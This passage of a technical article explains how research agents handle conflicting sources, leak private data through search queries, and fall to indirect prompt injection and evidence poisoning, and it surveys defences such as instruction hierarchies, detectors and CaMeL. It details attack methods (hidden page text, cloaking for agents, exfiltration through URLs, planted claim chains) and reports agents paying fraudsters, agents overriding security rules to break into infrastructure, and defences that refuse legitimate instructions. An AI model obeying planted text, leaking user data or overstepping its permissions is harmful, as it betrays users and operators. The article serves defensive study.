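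An operator shouldn't expect the agent to flag discrepancies unprompted. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) gave models about 1,000 words of text containing two conflicting answers, and nearly every reply mentioned only one. The main prompt asked for only a name, which made this more likely, but a report template with one cell per price would have much the same effect.

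Not every difference needs the same treatment. A prompt that *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reprints asks a model to classify disagreements between search results, with categories for superficial differences, outdated information and misinformation, among others. A similar scheme could work for the heat pumps:

| Kind of difference | Example | What the report should do |
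|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | A page rounds €9,400 to "about €9,000" | Use the listed price |
| Different coverage | A page includes installation | Use the listed price and state what it covers |
| Change over time | The supplier raised its price after issuing the list | Use the listed price, then give the new one with its date |
| Error | A page shows the price of a smaller model | Use the listed price and mention the error if readers are likely to see that page |
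| Opinion | Reviewers disagree about value for money | Attribute each view to its source |

Training can also improve how models handle conflicts. Zhao and colleagues scored answers by checking, in order, whether they cited a relevant source, cited more than one, used independent sources, and pointed out any conflict between them. If an answer did point out a conflict, they also checked whether it attributed each side and weighed the sources' authority and dates. They used the score to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from already retrieved pages. The share of answers that passed the first four checks rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

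But checking whether a statement is true doesn't show whether the agent used the source the user chose. *MiroEval* (2026), another benchmark that gives agents attachments as well as the web, checks statements against evidence from both. The supplier's website could support the €9,900 price in a report that still breaks the user's instruction. Only the final check of each price against the list would catch this.

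Reminding the agent of the supplied material during the run may also help. In one test by Walters and colleagues, the prompt contained a fact sheet with one outdated line, and the model had to find that line by searching. Repeating the whole prompt after the model opened each page fixed 41 of 157 failures (26.1%). The rate ranged from 4.5% to 57.1% across six model configurations.

### Supplied material that leaks into searches

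An agent can also leak the material a user supplied. An agent that has read a confidential price list may put its contents into search queries, which the search provider can see. Each query may look harmless, but somebody who reads them all can piece the information together.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 1,001 tasks. Most alternate between a company's private documents and a public collection of web pages, and the answer to one question supplies a detail for the next. For example, an agent might learn from a private file that a grocer's online traffic grew by 15%, then have to find a web page in which another figure is 15%. Its first queries name the grocer and ask about traffic, and a later one contains the number, so together they reveal the growth rate.

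Another model played an eavesdropper who saw only the web queries. It tried to work out what the agent was researching, to answer specific questions about the private documents, and to state facts from them without any questions to guide it. A run counted as leaking if at least one of its answers or stated facts was fully or partly right. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

| Version | Whole tasks solved | Runs that leaked |
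|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 34.0 |
| With an instruction not to leak | – | 25.5 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3 | 51.8 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| Same training, plus the instruction | 57.4 | 5.1 |
| Same training, plus a filter that removes all names from queries | 52.6 | 1.1 |

The instruction helped Qwen3-4B a little. Among the six models tested, it helped Gemma 4 31B a great deal and StepFun-3.5-Flash hardly at all. It worked mainly by making agents search the web less, not by changing what they wrote in their queries.

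Training the model for the task alone made leaks more common, as one would expect from a reward that ignores side constraints. The model learned to send 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8, which gave the eavesdropper more queries to draw on. With the privacy reward it still sent 5.1, but the share of queries that included the company's name fell from 42.9% to 16.8%.

The privacy reward has to catch a query that is harmless alone but revealing next to earlier ones. A small trained classifier estimates the probability $P$ that a set of queries leaks something. For each new batch $w$, the training software computes two costs:

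$c_{direct} = \max(0,\ P(w) - 0.5)$

$c_{mosaic} = \max(0,\ P(W) - \max(P(W \setminus w),\ 0.5))$

where $W$ is the new batch together with recent earlier ones, and $W \setminus w$ is the earlier ones alone. The penalty is the larger of the two costs. Suppose the new batch has a leak probability of 0.2 by itself and the earlier batches have 0.3, but together they have 0.9. The direct cost is 0 and the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4. The penalty therefore falls on the batch that completed the picture.

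StepFun-3.5-Flash served as the eavesdropper and also labeled the classifier's training data, so Qwen3-4B might have learned to fool only that model. Gurung and colleagues checked this by having Claude Opus 4.7 eavesdrop on 100 of the tasks. Opus extracted more, but the pattern held. Leaks occurred in 52.0% of runs by the original model, 75.7% after training for the task alone and 14.3% after privacy training. The private documents came from only three fictional companies, and none of the trained models had more than 7 billion parameters.

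For the heat-pump operator, these results mean that filtering out the client's name removes only part of the risk. A query about a supplier's €9,400 offer on forty units doesn't name the client, but it reveals the price and order size. As with the client's name, the harness can keep the price list from the sub-agents that search and give it only to the agent that writes the report.

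## Instructions planted in web pages

An agent can leak a price list or print the wrong price by accident, but an attacker can also cause these failures by planting a prompt injection in a web page. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because it arrives in material the agent fetches rather than in the user's request. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent or its operator and only needs to put text on a page the agent will read.

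### Why a model may obey a page

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so a program that counts the words in a document doesn't carry out the sentences it counts. Language models have no such separation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that applications put the developer's instructions and outside text into a single context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart.

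The harness labels each message with a role, but the labels reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence. Attention combines information from the whole sequence, so the operator's rule about client names and a sentence from a supplier's website pass through the same calculation. Training teaches the model to treat text with a tool label as having no authority. This tendency can be very strong, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that the model will always act on it.

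A research agent also can't ignore every suggestion on a page, because it has to follow leads. A planted instruction to visit a site may look much like a useful pointer to new test results.

### Text that readers never see

A web page's author can use styling to hide a paragraph from human readers by placing it far off the screen, setting it in white text on a white background, shrinking it to one pixel or covering it with a picture. A simple text extractor removes the styling and keeps the words, so the hidden paragraph looks to the model like part of the article.

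Other text is never displayed at all. Web servers send HTTP headers, short technical fields, ahead of each page, and the page itself may contain programmers' comments and descriptions meant for search engines. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, in these places:

| Location | Injections | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | Nothing |
| Page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | Depends on the styling |
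| Structured data for search engines and other software | 1,996 | Nothing |
| Comments in the code | 675 | Nothing |
| Page metadata | 221 | Usually nothing |

Of the injections in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible when the pages were loaded. Most of the others had disappeared since the original crawl.

How often models obey planted text varies with the format in which the harness passes on a page. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections and had 13 models summarise the pages in four formats, for 5,200 trials. Models obeyed the planted text in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with either the page's full code or a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The code and the snapshot preserve clues that a passage is hidden or out of place. With the raw server response, including headers, the rate was 0.2%, but a quarter of those trials ended in errors,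 mostly because the response was too long for the model. Plain text extraction should also remove any injection in a header, so the 3.9% may understate how often models obey planted text that reaches them.

Checking the source by hand may not reveal the attack. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a site can recognise an AI agent from technical details of its request and send it a different page from the one people and security crawlers get. A user who follows a citation in the heat-pump report could then find an article with no planted instructions.

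### One page through the loop

Suppose a dealer who sells one of the three heat pumps publishes an article on warranties, with a hidden paragraph addressed to AI agents. An attack would go like this:

1. The agent searches for warranty terms. The dealer has optimised the article for that search, so it appears near the top of the results.
2. The harness fetches the article, extracts its text and adds it to the context as a tool result.
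3. The model decides what to do next from a context that now includes the hidden paragraph. The user doesn't have to click on or approve anything.
4. If the model obeys the paragraph, its next query, a later request or the report will serve the dealer.

A changed query can misdirect the searches that follow it. The planted paragraph might send the agent to a testing institute that the dealer also controls, and the agent would plan its next searches around what it read there. Even if the harness later trimmed the original article from the context, the search would already have changed direction.

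The agent can also leak the user's price list, even if it can only search and read. To open a page, it sends the page's address to a server, and an address can include extra text. If the model adds the €9,400 offer to an address on the dealer's website, the dealer can read it in the server's log. A link in the finished report can leak data in the same way when the user clicks it, and a remote image can do so as soon as the user's software displays it.

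The simplest result is a slanted report that ranks the dealer's brand first or leaves out a shorter warranty. Luo and colleagues point out that dozens of correct citations may surround a corrupted conclusion, making it harder to notice. A planted instruction could also get the summariser to drop one of the user's rules, as Chen's compaction tests showed.

Agents that shop or manage accounts can do more immediate harm, because they act on websites. Luo and colleagues describe deep research agents as mostly read-only, with harm coming mainly through the report, but recent products also send emails, fill in forms and write code. The heat-pump agent can't pay a fraudster if it has no payment tool, but it reads many more unfamiliar pages than an agent that works on a few known sites.

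### What people have planted on the live web

To estimate how common injections are, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and then checked the matches, since many such phrases also appear in tutorials and articles about injections. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. This is a lower bound because the search could miss disguised wording and other languages, and the archive leaves out much of social media and any page that a site shows only to AI agents.

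They found more injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection can have more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
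| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of the planted instructions come from site owners who don't want AI systems to use their pages. The greatest risk to the heat-pump user is promotional instructions, which account for about a tenth of the cases. The most popular websites generally had fewer injections, but rates were higher on shopping and job-listing sites, including some popular ones.

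Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, scanned the headers of 217 million responses in a later crawl, from September 2026. She did the scan for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents. She found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, but nearly all of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Injection attempts came from 30 sites, and 22 of those were pranks. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. These sites could also serve AI agents a different page, but Andrews's count doesn't show that any of them did.

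Attacks may be increasing. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published no counts, so the increase could be from a small base. Most of the attackers seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of cases. But the two most common templates are requests for random numbers and for a story, which looks more like people copying a joke than organised tooling.

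Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two clearly fraudulent campaigns. In one, a website posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. It used structured data and a block of off-screen text to present a $3 licence as the way to fix an error, and anyone who paid in cryptocurrency got a fake key. The attacker had optimised the site for searches about the software, and ten code repositories linked to similar sites. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It used hidden text to tell AI systems to treat the fake address as the official one and rank it first.

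Zscaler, which also sells security products, tested 26 models on both sites. It gave the agent a payment tool that had no spending limit and used no real money. Four models paid for the licence: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. But the visible page included the same payment request for human developers, so some of these models may have paid because of a false claim rather than the hidden text.

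The DeBank test is closer to research, because the agent had to decide which sites to trust. No model accepted the fake site when it had the real one to compare it with. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. An agent that looks for a company's official site before judging others would therefore have some protection.

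### How often attacks succeed

Developers test their models against much more determined attackers than most of those on the live web. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text in response to earlier failures. Developers may also test a model with safeguards, such as filters that look for planted instructions, or without them. These are success rates for two Claude models from Anthropic and VentureBeat, in percent:

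| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, web browser, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8 | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0.0 | – |

The table's figures for Opus 4.5 are the share of all attacks that succeeded, while those for 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 show how often the attacker succeeded at least once in those attempts. The same model could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Results also depend heavily on the setting, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment.

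Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases, Fable 5 in 2.8%, Mythos 5 in 2.6% and Opus 5 in 2.0%. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions behind the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so these rates don't describe the newest Claude models.

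Google says indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Attackers can keep changing their methods, so a model that resists current attacks may fail against new ones.

The tests on research agents found little danger from planted instructions. Luo and colleagues compared several attacks in 3,520 sandboxed research runs and found prompt injection nearly ineffective, while an attack that contained no instructions was much more effective.

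Andrews tested Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code with instructions in HTTP headers. The models noticed the headers but didn't act on them by default. When the user asked them to follow the site's instructions, they obeyed the headers in seven of nine runs. The test was very small, but it shows how a brief can weaken a model's resistance to planted instructions. A user who tells the heat-pump agent to follow each supplier's instructions for getting a quote may be giving authority to text that the user can't see.

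### The risk over a whole run

A low success rate per page can add up over a long run. Let $q$ be the share of pages that are hostile and $s$ the chance that the agent obeys a hostile page. Each page then has a probability $qs$ of causing a successful attack. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in $n$ pages follows the same sum as the risk of leaking the client's name over many queries:

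$1 - (1 - qs)^n$

Suppose 0.1% of pages are hostile and 5% of those succeed. For a run of 200 pages, the risk is

$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.05)^{200} \approx 0.01$

or about 1%. A single user might never notice a problem, but an operator with 10,000 such runs should expect about 100 successful attacks. When the risk is this small, it is close to $nqs$, so an agent that reads twice as many pages takes about twice the risk. Context management could therefore raise the risk by making agents search more, as it did in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

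The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Hostile pages | Success per hostile page | Successful attacks in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.1% | 5% | 100 |
| A more resistant model | 0.1% | 2% | 40 |
| Rates measured by Khodayari and colleagues | 0.0008% | 3.9% | 0.6 |

The measured rates give a risk about 160 times lower than in the example, and many of the planted instructions that succeeded would be pranks, such as making the agent write a summary in the wrong language. But the rates come from pages picked at random from an archive, while an agent reads the pages that a search engine ranks highest for its queries. The fraudsters Zscaler described optimised their sites for particular searches, so people researching those subjects faced a much higher risk than the average.

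An attacker may not need to build a new site. Luo and colleagues cite WARP, a study in which one popular page appeared in 57–76% of research runs on its subject after a small edit. If a page with that reach contained an instruction that worked 5% of the time, it would affect about 3–4% of those runs. Reading fewer other pages would hardly reduce the risk, because nearly all of it would come from that one page.

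The formula also assumes that each hostile page has an independent chance of fooling the agent, which the results for Opus 4.6 contradict. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% by the eighth attempt ($1 - 0.822^8 \approx 0.79$), but it took about 200. Some attacks evidently had little chance however often the attacker tried. On the web, where so many injections come from a few templates, an agent that ignores a template once will probably ignore its copies too. An attacker who finds wording that works on a popular model can also expect it to work in many people's runs.

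## Giving retrieved text no authority to instruct

Operators can't stop people from planting instructions in web pages, so the defences have to be built into the agent. Developers usually start by training the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions much as OpenAI's chain of command does and puts tool results at the bottom.

### Training a model to rank instructions

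Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule. It starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from the top:

$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that leaves at least one response, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ if it doesn't

$C_i$ is the set of responses that obey role $i$'s instruction, and $B_i$ is the set of responses still allowed. The heat-pump operator's date rule removes every report that uses an older source. None of the remaining reports can satisfy a user's request for a field trial from 2022, so the model ignores that request. The 1,200-word limit is compatible with the date rule, so the limit applies.

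Taken literally, this rule gives web pages more authority than OpenAI's Model Spec does. Suppose a page asks AI systems to add a link to a dealer's website, and nothing in the operator's rules or the brief forbids it. Under this rule, the agent should add the link. Under the Model Spec, the agent has no reason to add it, because the page has no authority. Ranking retrieved text last is therefore a weaker rule than giving it no authority, and an agent can learn only the weaker rule from examples of conflicts.

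Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, build their examples like this:

1. A model writes a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. The lower-ranked message stays blank.
2. During training, an attacker model fills the blank with text meant to make the other model break the rule. It tries its text on the current version of that model, sees the result and revises.
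3. The model in training writes several replies to the finished example.
4. The program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the replies that passed more likely.

The rules are deliberately easy to follow, so a failure usually means the model obeyed the wrong message. A model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, so one group of examples contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without this group, the trained model scored 83.1% instead of 95.0% on avoiding needless refusals, although it resisted conflicting instructions slightly better.

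The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test with instructions planted in tool results, the score rose from 44% to 100%, and on CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose from 88% to 91%. But in ordinary conversation, the model's win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second model checked the replies. These tasks used the same kinds of rule as the training, so the rates don't apply to a research agent reading web pages.

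### Obedience as a minimum standard

A reward that adds obedience and helpfulness together lets a model make up for a broken rule with a more helpful answer. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, instead set a minimum for obedience and maximise helpfulness above it:

$\max_\theta J_{user}(\theta)$ subject to $J_{sys}(\theta) \geq \tau$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_{sys}$ is the average score for obeying the system message, and $\tau$ is the minimum, which they set at 0.7. $J_{user}$ is the average score for fulfilling the user's request, less a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A judge model scores each reply twice, once against each message, so that one score doesn't influence the other.

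Training compares the replies in a group, as GRPO does, and combines the two advantages:

$A = A_{user} + \lambda A_{sys}$

The weight $\lambda$ changes during training:

$\lambda_{new} = \max(0,\ \lambda - \eta(\bar{r}_{sys} - \tau))$

where $\bar{r}_{sys}$ is the group's average obedience score and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose one of two replies obeys the operator but helps the user less, so its advantages are +1 for obedience and −1 for helpfulness. Its total is $\lambda - 1$, and training favours it only when $\lambda$ is above 1. If obedience averages 0.5, $\lambda$ keeps rising until replies like this one win.

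This saves the developer from guessing how large a penalty should be. Like a fixed penalty, though, it doesn't help when every reply in a group breaks the rule equally.

These are the scores for Qwen3-4B on requests that conflicted with the system message:

| Training | Obeys the system message | Fulfils the user's request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Imitation of good answers | 0.61 | 0.41 |
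| Reward for obedience only | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Reward for helpfulness only | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HIPO gets most of the available helpfulness while meeting the minimum. But the minimum applies to the average across replies, so some replies can break the rule badly while others make up for them. That may be acceptable for a rule about tone, but not for a ban on client names.

### Reasoning about rank, and a missing kind of conflict

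Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to work out which instruction takes precedence before answering. They used 7,192 examples with rules that a program can check, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user requests to conflict with the system message. Qwen3-8B's score on the conflict tasks of IHEval, a benchmark for instruction hierarchies, rose from 46.5% to 63.5%. When trained without reasoning, the model scored only 45.3%.

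Newer models may need this training less. Prompting Qwen3.6-35B to think about which message takes precedence raised its score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and the training added only 1.5 points more. The extra reasoning uses more tokens at every step.

In October 2026, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues pointed out in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. This matters for agents that read web pages because a planted instruction often gives the agent a new goal, such as researching a different product.

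They filled the gap with 9,544 artificial examples. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside tags. The model therefore learns to process the lower-ranked instruction as data, which is closer to giving it no authority than to ranking it last.

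The measure of success was a model's score on tasks with a conflict divided by its score on the same tasks without one. A model that solves 80% of the tasks normally and 60% with a conflict gets 75%. Training raised the average by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In one test, the untrained Qwen tried to run an installation command from a software project's README, although the user had only asked for an analysis. The trained version wrote the analysis and asked before installing anything.

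| Method | Conflicts in training | Tests on tool results |
|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge | Higher-ranked against lower-ranked messages | Yes, two tests of planted instructions |
| HIPO | System against user | No |
| Reasoning about rank | System against user | Only as part of IHEval's combined score |
| Conflicts between goals | System against user | Yes, including planted instructions |

Tests of the fourth method suggest that training on user messages carries over to tool results, but they didn't include attackers who adapt to the trained model.

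### Marking and screening web pages

A harness can also change how it presents a page to the model. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, puts markers around retrieved text or encodes all of it, so that planted sentences no longer look like part of the conversation. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text.

Markers work better if the model has learned what they mean. StruQ, also from 2024, reserves special separators for genuine instructions and trains the model not to follow any instructions in the data section. Its successor, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a reply that ignores a planted instruction over one that obeys it. Meta SecAlign is a later model trained the same way.

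Detectors look for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small models trained to recognise typical prompt injections. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused it.

In a sandbox, Luo and colleagues had a model check each new page for a research agent and discard any with text meant to command an AI system. This detector caught every page with a planted instruction and discarded no harmless ones. But in runs without an attack, it raised average token use from 10,400 to 17,600 (about 69%).

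### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test these defences with a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead used adaptive attacks on 12 defences, some designed to stop planted instructions and others to stop users seeking harmful answers. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% and defeated StruQ in every case. PIGuard did somewhat better than other detectors, but attackers still got past it 71% of the time. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively solved every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search solved 69%.

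Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on detectors, access to the detector's confidence score. A dealer with a hidden paragraph wouldn't see that score, but could subscribe to the same research product and rewrite the paragraph until it worked. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most attacks that researchers have found on the live web are unsophisticated.

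He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, also measured whether the agent still did its job. These are their results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, in percent:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks done under fixed attack | Tasks done without attack |
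|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 32.1 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1 | 16.3 | 49.1 | 60.8 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 63.9 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 20.8 | 37.7 | 54.6 |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5 | 12.5 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| RETA | 2.9 | 2.9 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence. That can happen when a detector blocks a page that also contains information the agent needs. PIGuard made no clear difference against adaptive attacks.

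The adaptive rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, partly because the table averages six kinds of attack, whereas their rates are mostly for the one that worked best. The two studies also used different models and budgets. The adaptive column comes from only 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them, so it isn't directly comparable with the fixed-attack column.

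RETA, the method that He and colleagues propose, trains the model to check whether its next tool call follows from the user's request, which stays the same however an attacker words a planted instruction. The model still sometimes identified an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out. It also made the opposite mistake of refusing to use data from tool results that the task required. In the heat-pump run, that would mean rejecting a supplier's warranty terms because they came from a web page.

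A defence can block most attacks and still make the agent useless. In an adaptive test in *MINE* (2026), MELON and another defence kept attacks down by discarding the text needed for the answer, and their accuracy fell to 9.8% and 6.2%. The paper's own method reached 85.5% accuracy, with 4.8% of attacks succeeding. On a version of the test with longer texts, its accuracy fell to 65.1% and the attack success rate rose to 23.2%, which is a concern for agents that read long pages.

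### Limiting what a misled model can do

If some attacks will always succeed, the system around the model can limit the damage. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one plans the task and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text and has no tools. In the heat-pump run it would work like this:

1. The planning model reads the operator's rules and the brief. It writes a short program that searches for each supplier's warranty, opens the results, extracts the number of years and fills in a table.
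2. Ordinary software runs the program. For each page it calls the reading model, which returns the value the program asked for.
3. The software labels each value with its source and a list of who may see it. The €9,400 offer comes from the user's price list, and only the user may see it. The warranty term comes from a dealer's page.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. If the program tries to open a web address that contains the €9,400 offer, the software blocks it, because the dealer's server isn't on the list.

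A hidden paragraph on the dealer's page can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives the page. It can still make the reading model return ten years instead of five. If the program accepts only a whole number, the hidden paragraph can change that number but can't pass on any text. But a research report also needs explanations in prose, and those can contain a planted instruction, so the model that writes the report should have no tools either.

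The labels also allow finer control than ordinary permissions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a planted instruction can make a system that is allowed to send email put confidential data in a plausible message. But CaMeL can check where the contents of each message came from. The paper also warns that it is hard to prove that no information escapes, because CaMeL's programs are written in a form of Python.

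The same separation matters between agents. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps treating planted text as untrusted after one agent passes it to another. A heat-pump sub-agent's notes would also need to be treated as untrusted, since they may repeat instructions from a page it read.

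### A research plan has to change

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with little change in the number of tasks completed. But AgentDojo suits fixed-plan designs like CaMeL unusually well. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. He et al. left such designs out of their comparison because current tests can't judge them fairly. In some tasks a fixed plan makes the attack irrelevant, and in others it prevents the agent from getting information it needs.

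Research belongs mostly to the second group. A program written before the first search has no step for following up a lead, such as news that a supplier is about to withdraw a model. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixing the plan in advance can protect actions outside the research, such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research itself.

A compromise is to keep the agent's permissions fixed but let it choose its own steps. The part that searches could plan freely if the harness withheld the client's name, the price list and any messaging tool. An instruction planted in a source could still waste its searches or slant its notes. A separate program, written before the search, would put the supplied prices into the report.

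The operator could also let the reading model choose follow-up searches from a fixed list. With eight choices, a page can pass the planner at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, far too little to carry an instruction of its own. But someone would have to put each search, such as "check whether the product is still on sale", on the list beforehand, so this suits routine comparisons better than open questions.

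Reviewing only risky actions interrupts the agent less. *LivePI* (2026) describes a two-layer defence for OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. In 123 ordinary tasks, the agent made 899 tool calls, and the defence sent eight for review and blocked one. But a review of unusual tool calls may miss a slanted search, since searching is what a research agent normally does.

### Files that are meant to give instructions

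Suppose the heat-pump user attaches a report template and tells the agent to follow it. The template sets the section order and includes an instruction to leave out discontinued models. These instructions have the user's authority, but they look much like a prompt injection. A detector might remove them, and a model trained to treat every file as data might ignore them.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for not measuring how much overcautious defences damage legitimate work. Most instructions in outside text are harmless, as *AgentDyn* points out, and some are necessary. A testing laboratory's page might tell readers to subtract 5% from efficiency figures measured under an older standard. An agent that ignored this instruction because it was phrased as a command would compare the heat pumps incorrectly.

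*AlignSentinel* (2026) tries to distinguish instructions that fit the task from those that work against it. After attackers adapted to it, the detector missed 5–8% of harmful instructions, depending on the model it used. Its false alarm rate was 3–15%. If those rates held for web pages, a 60-page run would lose about two to nine harmless pages. If one page in a thousand were hostile, the same run would contain 0.06 hostile pages on average, so nearly every page the detector removed would be harmless.

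When the user supplies a file, such as the template, the harness could list the instructions it finds there before the first search, ask the user to confirm them, and pin the approved ones with the rest of the brief. It would then treat the file only as data. If somebody had slipped in a line about emailing the supplier, that line would appear on the list and the user could reject it.

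## Pages that steer research without giving instructions

In evidence poisoning, an attacker plants claims in web pages so that an agent reaches the attacker's conclusion by itself. Because the planted text contains no instructions, following the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect the agent, and a detector that looks for instructions won't catch the text.

### How one page leads to the next

The agent's own planning can multiply the effect of a planted claim. Suppose the heat-pump agent's first searches return 12 pages, including an article by a dealer who blames most breakdowns on "defrost fatigue", a term the dealer made up.

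1. The agent notes the claim and adds a subquestion about which supplier's units suffer least from defrost fatigue.
2. It searches for that phrase. Ordinary pages don't use it, so three of the four results come from other sites that the dealer runs.
3. The agent's notes now include four pages that treat defrost fatigue as a known problem, and it may plan more searches about it.

The dealer now accounts for four of the 16 pages (25%), up from one of 12 (8%), although only one of the four came up in a search about the user's question.

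In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked this loop in gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, using OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The agent first searches on the user's question and plans subtasks from the results. It then searches on each subtask and writes a short report on it, which can start another round of planning.

For each of 25 questions, the researchers chose a false account of the subject and had a language model draft five documents supporting it. Each document argued from an uncontroversial premise to one step of the account. Later documents cited earlier ones, so they looked like separate lines of research that had reached the same conclusion. For each search, the software mixed the planted documents with the real results, ranked them all by relevance, and passed on only as many as the real search had returned, so a planted document could reach the agent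 only by displacing a real one.

### Measuring a contaminated report

A report can absorb part of a false account without stating its conclusion, so Pan and colleagues scored individual claims. A model extracted 30 claims from each report, checked whether each matched a claim in the planted documents, and sorted them into five types. The types carry different weights (the examples here are about heat pumps):

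| Type of claim | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | The unit has a five-year warranty |
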